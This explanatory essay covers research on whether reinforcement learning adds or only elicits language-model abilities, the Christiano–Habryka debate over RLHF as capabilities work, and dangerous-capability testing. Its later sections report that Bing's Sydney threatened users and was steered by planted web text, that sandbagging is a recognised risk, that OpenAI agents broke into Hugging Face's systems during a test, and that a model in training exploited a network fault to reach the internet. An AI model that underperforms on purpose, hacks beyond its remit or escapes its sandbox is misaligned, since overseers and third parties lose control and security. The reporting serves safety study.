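Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of producing a correct answer in a group of eight, and it gets no partial credit for a promising start.

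### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on the same problems before and after RLVR, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, on six sets of mathematics problems ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a difficult competition. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with images.

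The trained models scored higher on a single attempt, but their base models caught up and then overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Base models also overtook two models that other groups had trained to do well on AIME, even though RLVR had given those two a lead of up to nearly 30 points on one attempt.

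Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it at three points during training.

| | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
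| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model was almost three times as likely to solve a new problem in one attempt, but it solved slightly fewer problems than before when given 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes correct solutions easier to sample but narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

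The first half of that conclusion is much better supported than the second. After 150 training steps, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts had fallen by less than a point, and three of the five other algorithms tested did at least as well as the base model on new problems. The clear losses came with longer training, which also generalised less. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones.

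The same pattern appears in individual problems. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one range of programming problems, the model from before RLVR solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the earlier model had missed.

The base models might have done even better with good prompts. Yue and colleagues gave them no worked examples, so that nothing in the prompt could help with the reasoning. Without examples, the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. The lack of examples probably exaggerates RLVR's advantage on one attempt. It also makes the base models' success at large $k$ more impressive.

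Pass@k can detect abilities that training adds. Yue and colleagues tested a 7B Qwen model that its developer had trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions expanded what the small model could do, while reinforcement learning on its own solutions apparently didn't. People sometimes assume the opposite, that imitation only brings out old abilities and reinforcement learning discovers new ones. Li and Liu argue that to tell whether training added capability, we need to know where the candidate answers came from, not just the name of the method.

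Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model could predict the trained model's solutions. On average, the tokens in those solutions were about as predictable to the base model as those in its own more typical solutions. But the test used only two AIME problems, and an average can obscure a decisive step that the base model was very unlikely to take. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity, the usual measure of predictability, by only about 1.4%.

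### Were the extra successes guesses?

Lucky guesses could matter a lot on AIME. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer on 64% of the problems. A base model that writes many different wrong solutions might benefit from lucky guesses more than a trained model that keeps repeating the same one.

Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the GSM8K problems that a model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. The base model had 25 such problems and reached the answer by correct reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The trained model also had 25 and did so on 23.

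For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right when it had to answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Of the hardest remaining problems that each model solved, the base model had a valid solution for five out of six (they excluded a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model for four out of six. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that the base model was guessing more than the trained model. Guessing probably doesn't explain the programming results either, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

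### Choosing among habits from pretraining

If RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more common, the pretraining data should determine which solutions it favours. Developers rarely disclose enough about that data to test this, so for *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They added three large sets of solved mathematics problems to the pretraining data, two with solutions written as code in different styles and one with solutions in ordinary language. Because each set had a recognisable format, they could see which one a model was imitating.

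During reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, the 150M model switched almost entirely to one of the code formats in its first pass through the problems, which was also when its accuracy rose most. Its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training. A 1B model pretrained on the same mixture came to answer mostly in ordinary language instead, perhaps because it was large enough to solve the problems that way.

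At the start of one run, 62% of the model's answers used one code format and 28% used another, but during training the model settled on the second, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the model settled on that less accurate format instead and ended with a lower score. Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify a worse way of answering if pretraining has made it common enough.

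This resembles GPT-3's change from listing exercises to answering requests, since the model already had several ways of responding and training selected one. But selection can't explain all of the improvement, because Zhao and colleagues also pretrained a model on just one of the formats, and reinforcement learning still improved its accuracy. The model became more consistent in details such as how it punctuated its code, but the scores don't show whether it also learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

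### Learning to combine two skills

A base model's pretraining may have included problems very similar to those in a benchmark, in which case RLVR has little left to add. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing a task. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of text and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. As a made-up example, suppose func_15 reverses a string and func_16 doubles its first letter. Then func_16(func_15("cat")) is "ttac", and a model can work this out only if it knows both functions and applies them in the right order.

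They first taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each function separately. The model wrote solutions while shown the function's definition, and they then trained it on its correct solutions with the definition removed. Next, they continued the training in different ways, with the definitions still hidden. They trained on combinations of some of the functions and tested on combinations of the others, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

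| Training after the model knew each function | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |

Training on pairs also raised accuracy on combinations of four functions from 1% to about 15%, though the model had never trained on more than two. The skill carried over to a number puzzle called Countdown, but only if the model already had the basic skills for it.

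The rise on three functions alone doesn't show an added ability, because the model already succeeded on about 5% of attempts before training. If that rate were the same for every problem, it would have solved 92% of them within 50 attempts. Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after training. On difficult combinations, where the earlier model scored near zero even with many attempts, reinforcement learning raised the score substantially, which counts as an added ability by the definition used here. They suggest that Yue and colleagues missed such gains because they tested mostly on problems the base models could already solve with enough attempts, so the models didn't need to learn anything new in training.

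That may explain part of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain the AIME results very well. The base model never solved seven of those problems, so RLVR had room to improve on it, but the model trained with RLVR didn't solve any of the seven either.

It is also unclear how readily models learn to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills did well on each, often scoring above 69%, but almost always failed on problems that required combining them. Yuan and colleagues answer that *OMEGA*'s training never rewarded combining skills, and their own model failed in the same way when they trained it on single functions.

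*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their result. Its models practised on chains of three to five algebra problems, each using the answer to the one before. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal if the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains, but didn't help at all without them, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

The difference may come from how often each model succeeded before training. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, and their model must have solved some of them, since the imitation experiment used the model's own correct solutions. A model that starts with longer chains may never produce a correct answer to reward.

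*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on an artificial grammar in which every step is visible. Training first strengthened the individual steps, then joined them into shorter procedures that the model could reuse. This worked only if pretraining had already partly organised the steps into procedures; knowing the separate rules wasn't enough. If that is typical, reinforcement learning does something between eliciting an ability the base model already had and teaching one from nothing.

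### Reinforcement learning before pretraining has finished

Another way to give RLVR more room to improve a model is to start from a weaker one. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a large share of them mathematical, and applied RLVR directly to copies saved along the way.

The copy trained on only 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on one attempt before RLVR and about 18% afterwards. Its success within 32 attempts also rose considerably. When Bansal and colleagues applied SFT first, reinforcement learning still improved single attempts but slightly lowered success within 32, much as Yue and colleagues had found. They conclude that this drop comes from the SFT stage, where the model has already been trained on solutions to the same questions.

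SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues still saw the narrowing when they applied RLVR directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. But Zhao and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers haven't disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in its pretraining data. A Qwen base model may therefore have been trained on much of what SFT would otherwise have provided. On that reading, the more worked solutions a model has already learned from, in pretraining or SFT, the less RLVR adds.

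The early copies were limited to 32 attempts and might have caught up with more. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base model sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to draw level. Some runs on the earliest copies didn't improve them, and the reported gains come only from the runs that did. On harder competition problems, RLVR applied directly to the copies was less effective. A 4-billion-parameter model gained no more from it than the smaller one, but adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining increased the gain substantially.

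Even on GSM8K, SFT on about 23 different solutions per problem beat reinforcement learning when the model had 8 or 32 attempts at each problem, so reinforcement learning wasn't the best way to expand the range of problems the model could solve. That much good data is expensive, but the comparison is another reason not to assume that RLVR explores new solutions while SFT only copies the ones it is given.

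### Two properties of the starting model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that "does reinforcement learning create new capabilities?" has no general answer, because the result depends on two properties of the starting model. One is whether it ever produces complete correct solutions within a feasible number of attempts. The other is whether it has the component skills. Qu measures the first as pass@k at the largest affordable $k$, and the second by testing each step separately and taking the lowest success rate,

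$$\hat c(x)=\min_j q_j(x),$$

where $q_j(x)$ is the model's chance of carrying out step $j$ of problem $x$ when told exactly what to do.

These give three regimes. In *amplification*, the model has the component skills and sometimes produces full solutions, so RLVR can make those solutions more common. Qu places the results of Yue and colleagues in this regime. A *composition-limited* model can do every step but almost never puts them together. RLVR may add an ability here, as it did for Yuan and colleagues, but only if the model happens to produce some complete solutions during training. An *acquisition-limited* model lacks at least one of the skills and probably needs other training first.

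Qu suggests separating the second case from the third by giving a model the first few steps of a correct solution and seeing whether it can finish. If it often can, it probably has the later skills but struggles to plan or connect the steps.

Qu tested the framework on three small models with a task based on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F to 48210 gives 82104, and applying G to that gives 12104. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the program checked every intermediate string, so models got no credit for guessing the final answer.

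The table shows the share of 150 new problems that each model solved within 64 attempts, before and after the same reinforcement learning. The figures after training are averages of three runs.

| What the model had learned first | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
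| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

Both Qwen models knew F and G almost perfectly, but reinforcement learning failed until a hundred mixed examples had led them to produce some complete solutions. With 300 mixed examples, Qwen3 could solve 89% of the problems within 64 attempts even before reinforcement learning. The training then mostly improved its reliability, raising its success rate on a single attempt from 75% to 99%.

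Gemma seemed to be an exception, since it improved without having solved any of the test problems beforehand. Qu checked the training logs and found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start the improvement. We would have said that training added the ability if we had seen only Gemma's 9,600 failed attempts on the test problems, but with its attempts on the training problems as well, we could say that training amplified a very rare ability. Both conclusions are right for the budgets they are based on, so a budget needs to specify the problems as well as the number of attempts.

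The experiments give much stronger evidence that full solutions matter than that component skills do. The models that learned F and then saw 300 mixed examples still failed almost every test of G by itself, but used it correctly inside some longer problems. Testing G separately therefore missed a skill they had, and by that test they should have been poor candidates for reinforcement learning. Qu acknowledges that the second property hasn't yet been shown to predict anything the first doesn't. The framework also has no principled thresholds between its regimes. The experiments used two operations on five digits, which is far simpler than AIME, and real mathematics problems can be divided into steps in many ways.

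### What carries over to RLHF

A model that doesn't improve under RLVR because all its attempts fail will have much the same problem under RLHF, unless the reward model can give partial credit.

Yue and colleagues' results also make it less likely that RLHF added much mathematical ability. If rewarding exactly the correct answers mainly made existing solutions more frequent, a noisier reward based on people's preferences probably wouldn't do more on the same problems. Preference training most likely improved Llama 3 8B's school mathematics by amplifying solutions the model could already produce.

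The evidence for added abilities applies less well to RLHF. Yuan and colleagues could reward every correct combination of functions because a program could check the answer. A reward model could do the same only if it could identify the correct answer, and most requests to InstructGPT had no single right answer. So these experiments show that reinforcement learning can add an ability to a language model, but they don't show that OpenAI's RLHF did.

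It is also unclear whether the KL penalty in RLHF would keep a model from losing rare solutions. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty kept pass@64 stable, with little loss of accuracy on a single attempt. But when Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@128 fell well below that of a model trained without one.

### Does the argument from small compute still hold?

OpenAI's figure of less than 2% is for InstructGPT alone, and RLVR gives developers a reason to use much more compute for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained too long against a reward model eventually exploits the reward model's mistakes. A program that marks answers correctly has far fewer mistakes to exploit, so longer training can keep improving the model if there are enough suitable problems. Yue and colleagues credit large-scale RLVR with the advances of reasoning models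 such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. For models like these, any argument that reinforcement learning took a tiny share of the compute needs a figure for the particular model.

This also limits what we can infer from the academic experiments. In the longest run in Yue and colleagues' table, the model wrote about 460,000 answers, assuming one batch per step. If every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would be 3.8 billion tokens, slightly less than Bansal and colleagues' 1B model had read at its earliest useful checkpoint. The run also went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, which may be why success within 256 attempts declined. A laboratory with far more problems and compute might not see that decline, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a larger run could eventually overtake the base model.

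But even with an accurate figure for compute, we couldn't tell whether training had added an ability. In Qu's experiment, Gemma learned to combine F and G in 150 updates, while the two Qwen models learned nothing from the same 150.

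## Was RLHF research capabilities work?

Several of the people who developed RLHF for language models did so to make AI safer. Others who share their concern have accused them of doing capabilities work, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful or brings more powerful ones sooner, whatever its purpose. Knowing whether RLHF added abilities or only elicited them can't settle this accusation without a further claim about how research brings danger closer, and that claim may be false.

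### Two arguments with a missing premise

The defence of RLHF would go like this:

1. RLHF only made abilities that models already had easier to call up.
2. Only research that gives models new abilities brings dangerous AI closer.
3. So RLHF research was not capabilities work.

The accusation has the same shape:

1. RLHF gave models new abilities.
2. Any research that gives models new abilities brings dangerous AI closer.
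3. So RLHF research was capabilities work.

Most of the evidence about InstructGPT and its successors bears on the first premise of each argument. Even if the defenders are right about that premise, their argument still depends on the claim that eliciting an ability is harmless, which could be false in two fairly obvious ways.

One is reliability. If a task has 20 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. The weaker model would almost certainly succeed within 40 attempts, so the improvement counts as elicitation under the definition used here. But someone planning a break-in that will be noticed if it fails gets only one attempt, so the difference between the models matters a lot to them.

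The other is revenue, which a developer can spend on pretraining a larger model. A model that answers requests is easier to sell than one that continues lists of exercises, so RLHF could bring more powerful AI sooner even if it added no ability to the model it was applied to.

Critics who call RLHF research capabilities work also assume that giving a model a new ability brings danger closer, which is doubtful. If RLHF taught a model to decline questions it would get wrong, that would be a new ability, but it would hardly increase the danger. Even a worrying new ability makes little difference if another laboratory would have produced it a month later.

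### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano was first author of the 2017 paper in which a simulated robot learned backflips from human comparisons, and he led OpenAI's work on training language models from human feedback before he left at the start of 2021. In 2023 he published a defence of that work. He thought the simplest plausible ways to make AI safe involve training a system on people's judgements of what it does. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to considered this impractical because human judgements are expensive, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start on fixes such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

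Christiano says that RLHF doesn't appear to increase the capabilities directly relevant to risk, and that it affects risk indirectly, by making AI systems more useful. His argument doesn't rely on the claim that RLHF added nothing. He thinks it is unwise to hold back AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

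Results from later models mostly support him on direct effects. GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed with RLHF, and we would expect it to have risen if RLHF had made the model more capable in general. The main exception is persuasion. Experiments published after his essay found that RLHF made models much more likely to convince people of wrong answers.

He also argues that RLHF was replaceable. Imitation learning (supervised training on good examples) works nearly as well, he says, and cruder methods can fix many of the obvious problems. As models improve, RLHF becomes more valuable, but the likelihood that someone would have developed it anyway also rises. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so he expects their accidental contribution to be small unless the details of a case show otherwise.

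Christiano made what he called a wild guess at how much his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had accelerated AI. He thought it put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not among the top ten. He also thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Both include his language-model training as well as RLHF, so his estimate for RLHF alone would presumably be lower.

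### Would avoiding RLHF have left an overhang?

Christiano also argues that RLHF reduced a capability overhang, a gap between what existing models could do and what people had so far got them to do. If no one had made language models easy to use, people would have underestimated them for longer. Progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt, once people realised their mistake and investment caught up.

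He makes the same point about spending. Suppose the first AI able to transform the economy costs \$1 billion to train, when investors could easily afford \$10 billion. Developers could then quickly increase their spending tenfold, and capabilities might jump before anyone had studied the earlier system. If the first such training run already costs \$10 billion, there is less room for a jump. Christiano also believes that most of the useful safety work will happen once researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, so he puts a low value on extra time before then. He concludes that these effects cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing down.

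This argument depends on RLHF eliciting abilities that models already have. To the extent that RLHF added abilities instead, avoiding it would not have let hidden ones build up. The evidence that prompts and small training sets can turn base models into assistants therefore helps Christiano's argument.

This also creates a difficulty for him. If imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, developers who avoided RLHF would have used imitation instead, so there wouldn't have been much of an overhang. The best reading is that he is giving critics two arguments to answer, though both can't hold in full. Avoiding RLHF would have achieved little if other methods had replaced it, and would have led to a more abrupt change later if they hadn't.

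A critic could answer the second point by arguing that delayed investment is not fully made up later. Each year's investment pays for data centres and trains engineers, which speeds up the next year's progress, so a late start may leave the field permanently behind where it would have been. A year before the money arrives may also be worth more than Christiano thinks if governments can use it to prepare. How much of a delay lasts is an empirical question about investment, and experiments with language models don't help answer it.

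### What was ChatGPT worth?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he was very confused by the claim that RLHF mattered little commercially. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between it and GPT-3. His best guess was that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an investment of about \$10 billion, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. He also questioned whether RLHF was bound to happen, since no capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

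Habryka was wrong that RLHF was the only real difference, because ChatGPT came from a newer family of models with better pretraining. Christiano pointed this out, but he put more weight on three other things: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, it had released ChatGPT in a form that anyone could try, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He argued that people were going to find out sooner or later, and at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4.

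He also objected to how credit was assigned. If ChatGPT is credited with \$10 billion of investment, and so are GPT-3, Google's early research, Microsoft's willingness to invest and every other cause that seems decisive, the total will far exceed the variation in investment to be explained. He later partly withdrew this objection, because when many independent causes push a total up or down, their variances add up rather than their sizes. If investment has a standard deviation of \$100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it up or down by \$10 billion, because $100\times 10^2=100^2$.

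Habryka then explained his figure. He estimated total AI investment in 2023 at \$200–500 billion, including what large technology companies spend internally. He thought that investment varies by about half from year to year, and that the success or failure of particular products explains about half of that variation. Products would then account for \$50–125 billion, and ChatGPT's \$10 billion would be 8–20% of that. He considered this share reasonable because ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product yet. Another commenter thought the totals were too high and guessed that the major companies would invest closer to \$50 billion combined.

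Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. On that definition, he was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2–5%. The two then estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of the ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF | little, since supervised training would have had a very similar effect | at least half |

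Habryka's estimate was higher mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards general AI than most AI investment does. He guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as effective. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Separately, he worried about the number of companies in the race, because he expected Microsoft and Google to be less careful than the existing laboratories and harder to regulate. One commenter suggested that regulation might instead become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and a public alarmed by sudden progress might demand them.

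All these numbers are guesses multiplied by guesses, but they show where the disagreement lies. The midpoints of the two ranges for ChatGPT differ by a factor of about five. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's range, it brought powerful AI forward by 4–8 weeks. Christiano gave no share, but if we assume a tenth, his range for RLHF is three days at most, and the midpoints for RLHF differ by a factor of 24. So even full agreement about ChatGPT's effect on investment would leave most of the dispute about RLHF unresolved.

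### Would good dialogues have done as well?

The likely crux, which Habryka identified, was whether ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only by supervised learning on good dialogues. Christiano believed it would have, and Habryka didn't. Habryka thought that good dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave OpenAI finer control, particularly over whether the model said something scandalous. He regarded scandalous output as the main problem with earlier chatbots, whereas Christiano thought the main problem was that the underlying models were far weaker.

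For ordinary answers, the evidence favours Christiano. The comparisons he knew of between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which it also trained with reinforcement learning, suggested a real but modest difference. In LIMA, published later in 2023, supervised training on a thousand examples produced an assistant whose answers people liked fairly well. People preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model, but picking the best of three answers from the supervised model could in principle have done as well.

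But text-davinci-002 and LIMA both learned partly from examples that people had rated highly. So even if imitation works nearly as well as reinforcement learning, developers may still have needed the human feedback.

Comparing ordinary answers may also understate the difference between supervised training and RLHF. One commenter guessed that the two methods differ only modestly in how well they produce good responses but more in how well they prevent bad ones, and that the bad ones largely determine whether a company will release a product. A model that gives a shocking reply once in 10,000 conversations will look fine in a comparison of a few hundred answers. At a million conversations a day, it will give about 100 such replies, and some of them will reach the newspapers.

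ChatGPT's popularity fits both views. After the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. But a free chat window and a better base model would also have attracted users. Other people in the discussion were also divided. One thought the convenient interface explained most of the excitement. Another had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out, though he admitted he might have prompted the older model badly.

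### Bing's chatbot as a test case

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot soon became notorious for arguing with and threatening users, often under its internal name, Sydney. Habryka saw it as the experiment they needed, because Microsoft seemed to have used the next best method after RLHF, and he thought the result was unfit to sell.

The writer Gwern Branwen guessed, in a comment under *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. Microsoft had had less than two and a half months since ChatGPT's release, too little time to build an RLHF system from scratch. Sydney also tended to repeat itself, as base models do but ChatGPT rarely did. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI work on the project, talked about fine-tuning and about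 classifiers that detect harmful conversations when she described how the company had prepared the model, but she didn't mention reinforcement learning.

Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing it without more training. Branwen took this as confirmation that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. The report makes his guess more likely, but "more training" could mean several things, and if a speaker didn't mention reinforcement learning, that is weak evidence that no one used it.

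Even if the guess is right, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. One commenter argued that Microsoft had simply trained the model badly, since text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA hadn't shown the same repetition, though neither was trained with RLHF. Habryka was sceptical and suggested a bet. Sydney could also search the web, which ChatGPT couldn't do at the time. It found articles about its own strange behaviour, and users planted text online to steer it. Microsoft's repairs don't isolate the effect of RLHF either, because within a few weeks it limited the length of conversations, changed the prompts and introduced some models with RLHF.

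If Sydney does support Habryka's view, the support has little to do with added ability. Microsoft said that Sydney's underlying model was more powerful than ChatGPT's, but Sydney was less marketable because of what it did with its abilities. Habryka can therefore hold that RLHF was capabilities work and still agree that it only elicits what pretraining taught, so the experiments on pass@k and prompting can't refute him.

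### Judging safety research by its side effects

The same question comes up for any safety research that makes AI systems work better. Researchers sometimes call such research's unwanted contribution to AI progress a capabilities externality, borrowing the economists' word for a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Judging a project by its externalities means comparing how much it improves safety with how much it speeds up AI in general, whatever its purpose.

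Judged by test scores, RLHF's side effect on capabilities looks small but not zero. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score or the small InstructGPT model's scores on fixed-answer tests, but preference training made Llama 3 8B much better at solving school mathematics problems in a single attempt.

Another standard is how closely, across many models, scores on the tests that safety researchers use to measure progress correlate with scores on ordinary tests of ability. If the correlation is almost perfect, the safety score will rise anyway as developers build more capable models, and a researcher who raises it may only have made a model more capable.

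People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger, so human preference is not just a measure of general ability. GPT-4's base model did barely better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and RLHF then improved its score substantially, without a similar gain on exams. These few comparisons suggest that RLHF improved something that making models larger did not, though a proper check would need many models.

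RLHF could be worth so much money because pretraining larger models had not made them helpful. Someone who applied either standard to test scores in the autumn of 2022 would probably have concluded that RLHF was not capabilities work, a few weeks before ChatGPT started the investment boom that Habryka was worried about. An assessment of the externality has to include a technique's effect on demand, which is much harder to measure than an exam score.

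The weeks by which RLHF accelerated AI development have to be weighed against the value of having it early. Christiano considers it a fairly strong objection that most of the research meant to follow RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and only started to with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models of a few billion parameters, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale, which reduces the value of having had RLHF early. Christiano thought the better case against his old team was that safety-minded people had helped to train large language models at all.

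### Testing for danger when training reveals ability

Whether or not RLHF counts as capabilities research, the evidence for elicitation matters to anyone who tests whether a model is dangerous. If a little training can reveal an ability, a test on a model that hasn't had that training will understate the risk.

If a model can carry out a dangerous task once in 100 attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts will probably see only failures. A determined user will eventually succeed, and a developer who later rewards the rare successes may make them routine. RLHF can also hide an ability from testers by teaching a model to refuse. Testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who found a way around it. The experiment that restored GPT-2's toxic language by adjusting seven units illustrates this.

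So a tester should try hard to bring out the ability, with good prompts, many attempts and some fine-tuning, and use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Developers accepted this early on. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post on the company's first frontier safety policy, from 2023, describes a plan to fine-tune models for dangerous capabilities and then test them with and without safeguards, at least every time effective training compute doubled. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of three developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all included tests designed to elicit a model's full capabilities.

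In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi argued that no testing team can elicit everything internet users will once a model is public, so developers should set their thresholds low enough to allow for what users find later.

More recent documents add the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists this behavior, called sandbagging, among the risks the company is researching but doesn't yet track formally. The update also set two levels for dangerous capabilities, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open new ones.

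OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows the policy in use. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It acted on that doubt before it had proof, which is sensible if tests tend to understate ability. *Path to Astra* (2026) then reported that the model had reached that level. Some of Astra's published scores came from a version with special access for security work rather than the default one. The default version refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to get round its safeguards, so OpenAI would have learned much less about what Astra could do by testing only that version.

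When a developer should test a model depends partly on whether training after pretraining adds abilities. If it only elicits them, the developer could in principle find the model's most dangerous abilities by testing the base model thoroughly. If it adds them, even a perfect test of the base model will miss some, and the developer has to keep testing as training goes on. OpenAI now does this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training, and a safety review before the model moves to each new stage. Continued testing is the prudent choice for a developer who doesn't know which view is right.

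A November 2026 proposal from OpenAI fits less well with that caution. OpenAI suggested that developers agree on capability thresholds, each requiring more safeguards, and base them on perplexity together with other evaluations, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is what pretraining trains it to do. It would be a good guide to danger if a model's abilities all came from pretraining and developers always elicited them equally well, but two models with the same perplexity can differ as much as GPT-3 and an assistant made from it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch.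 The other evaluations would have to detect those improvements.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI began to treat reinforcement learning as a dangerous stage of development in its own right. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements.

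According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI later halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, after a model in training exploited a fault in the company's network settings on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

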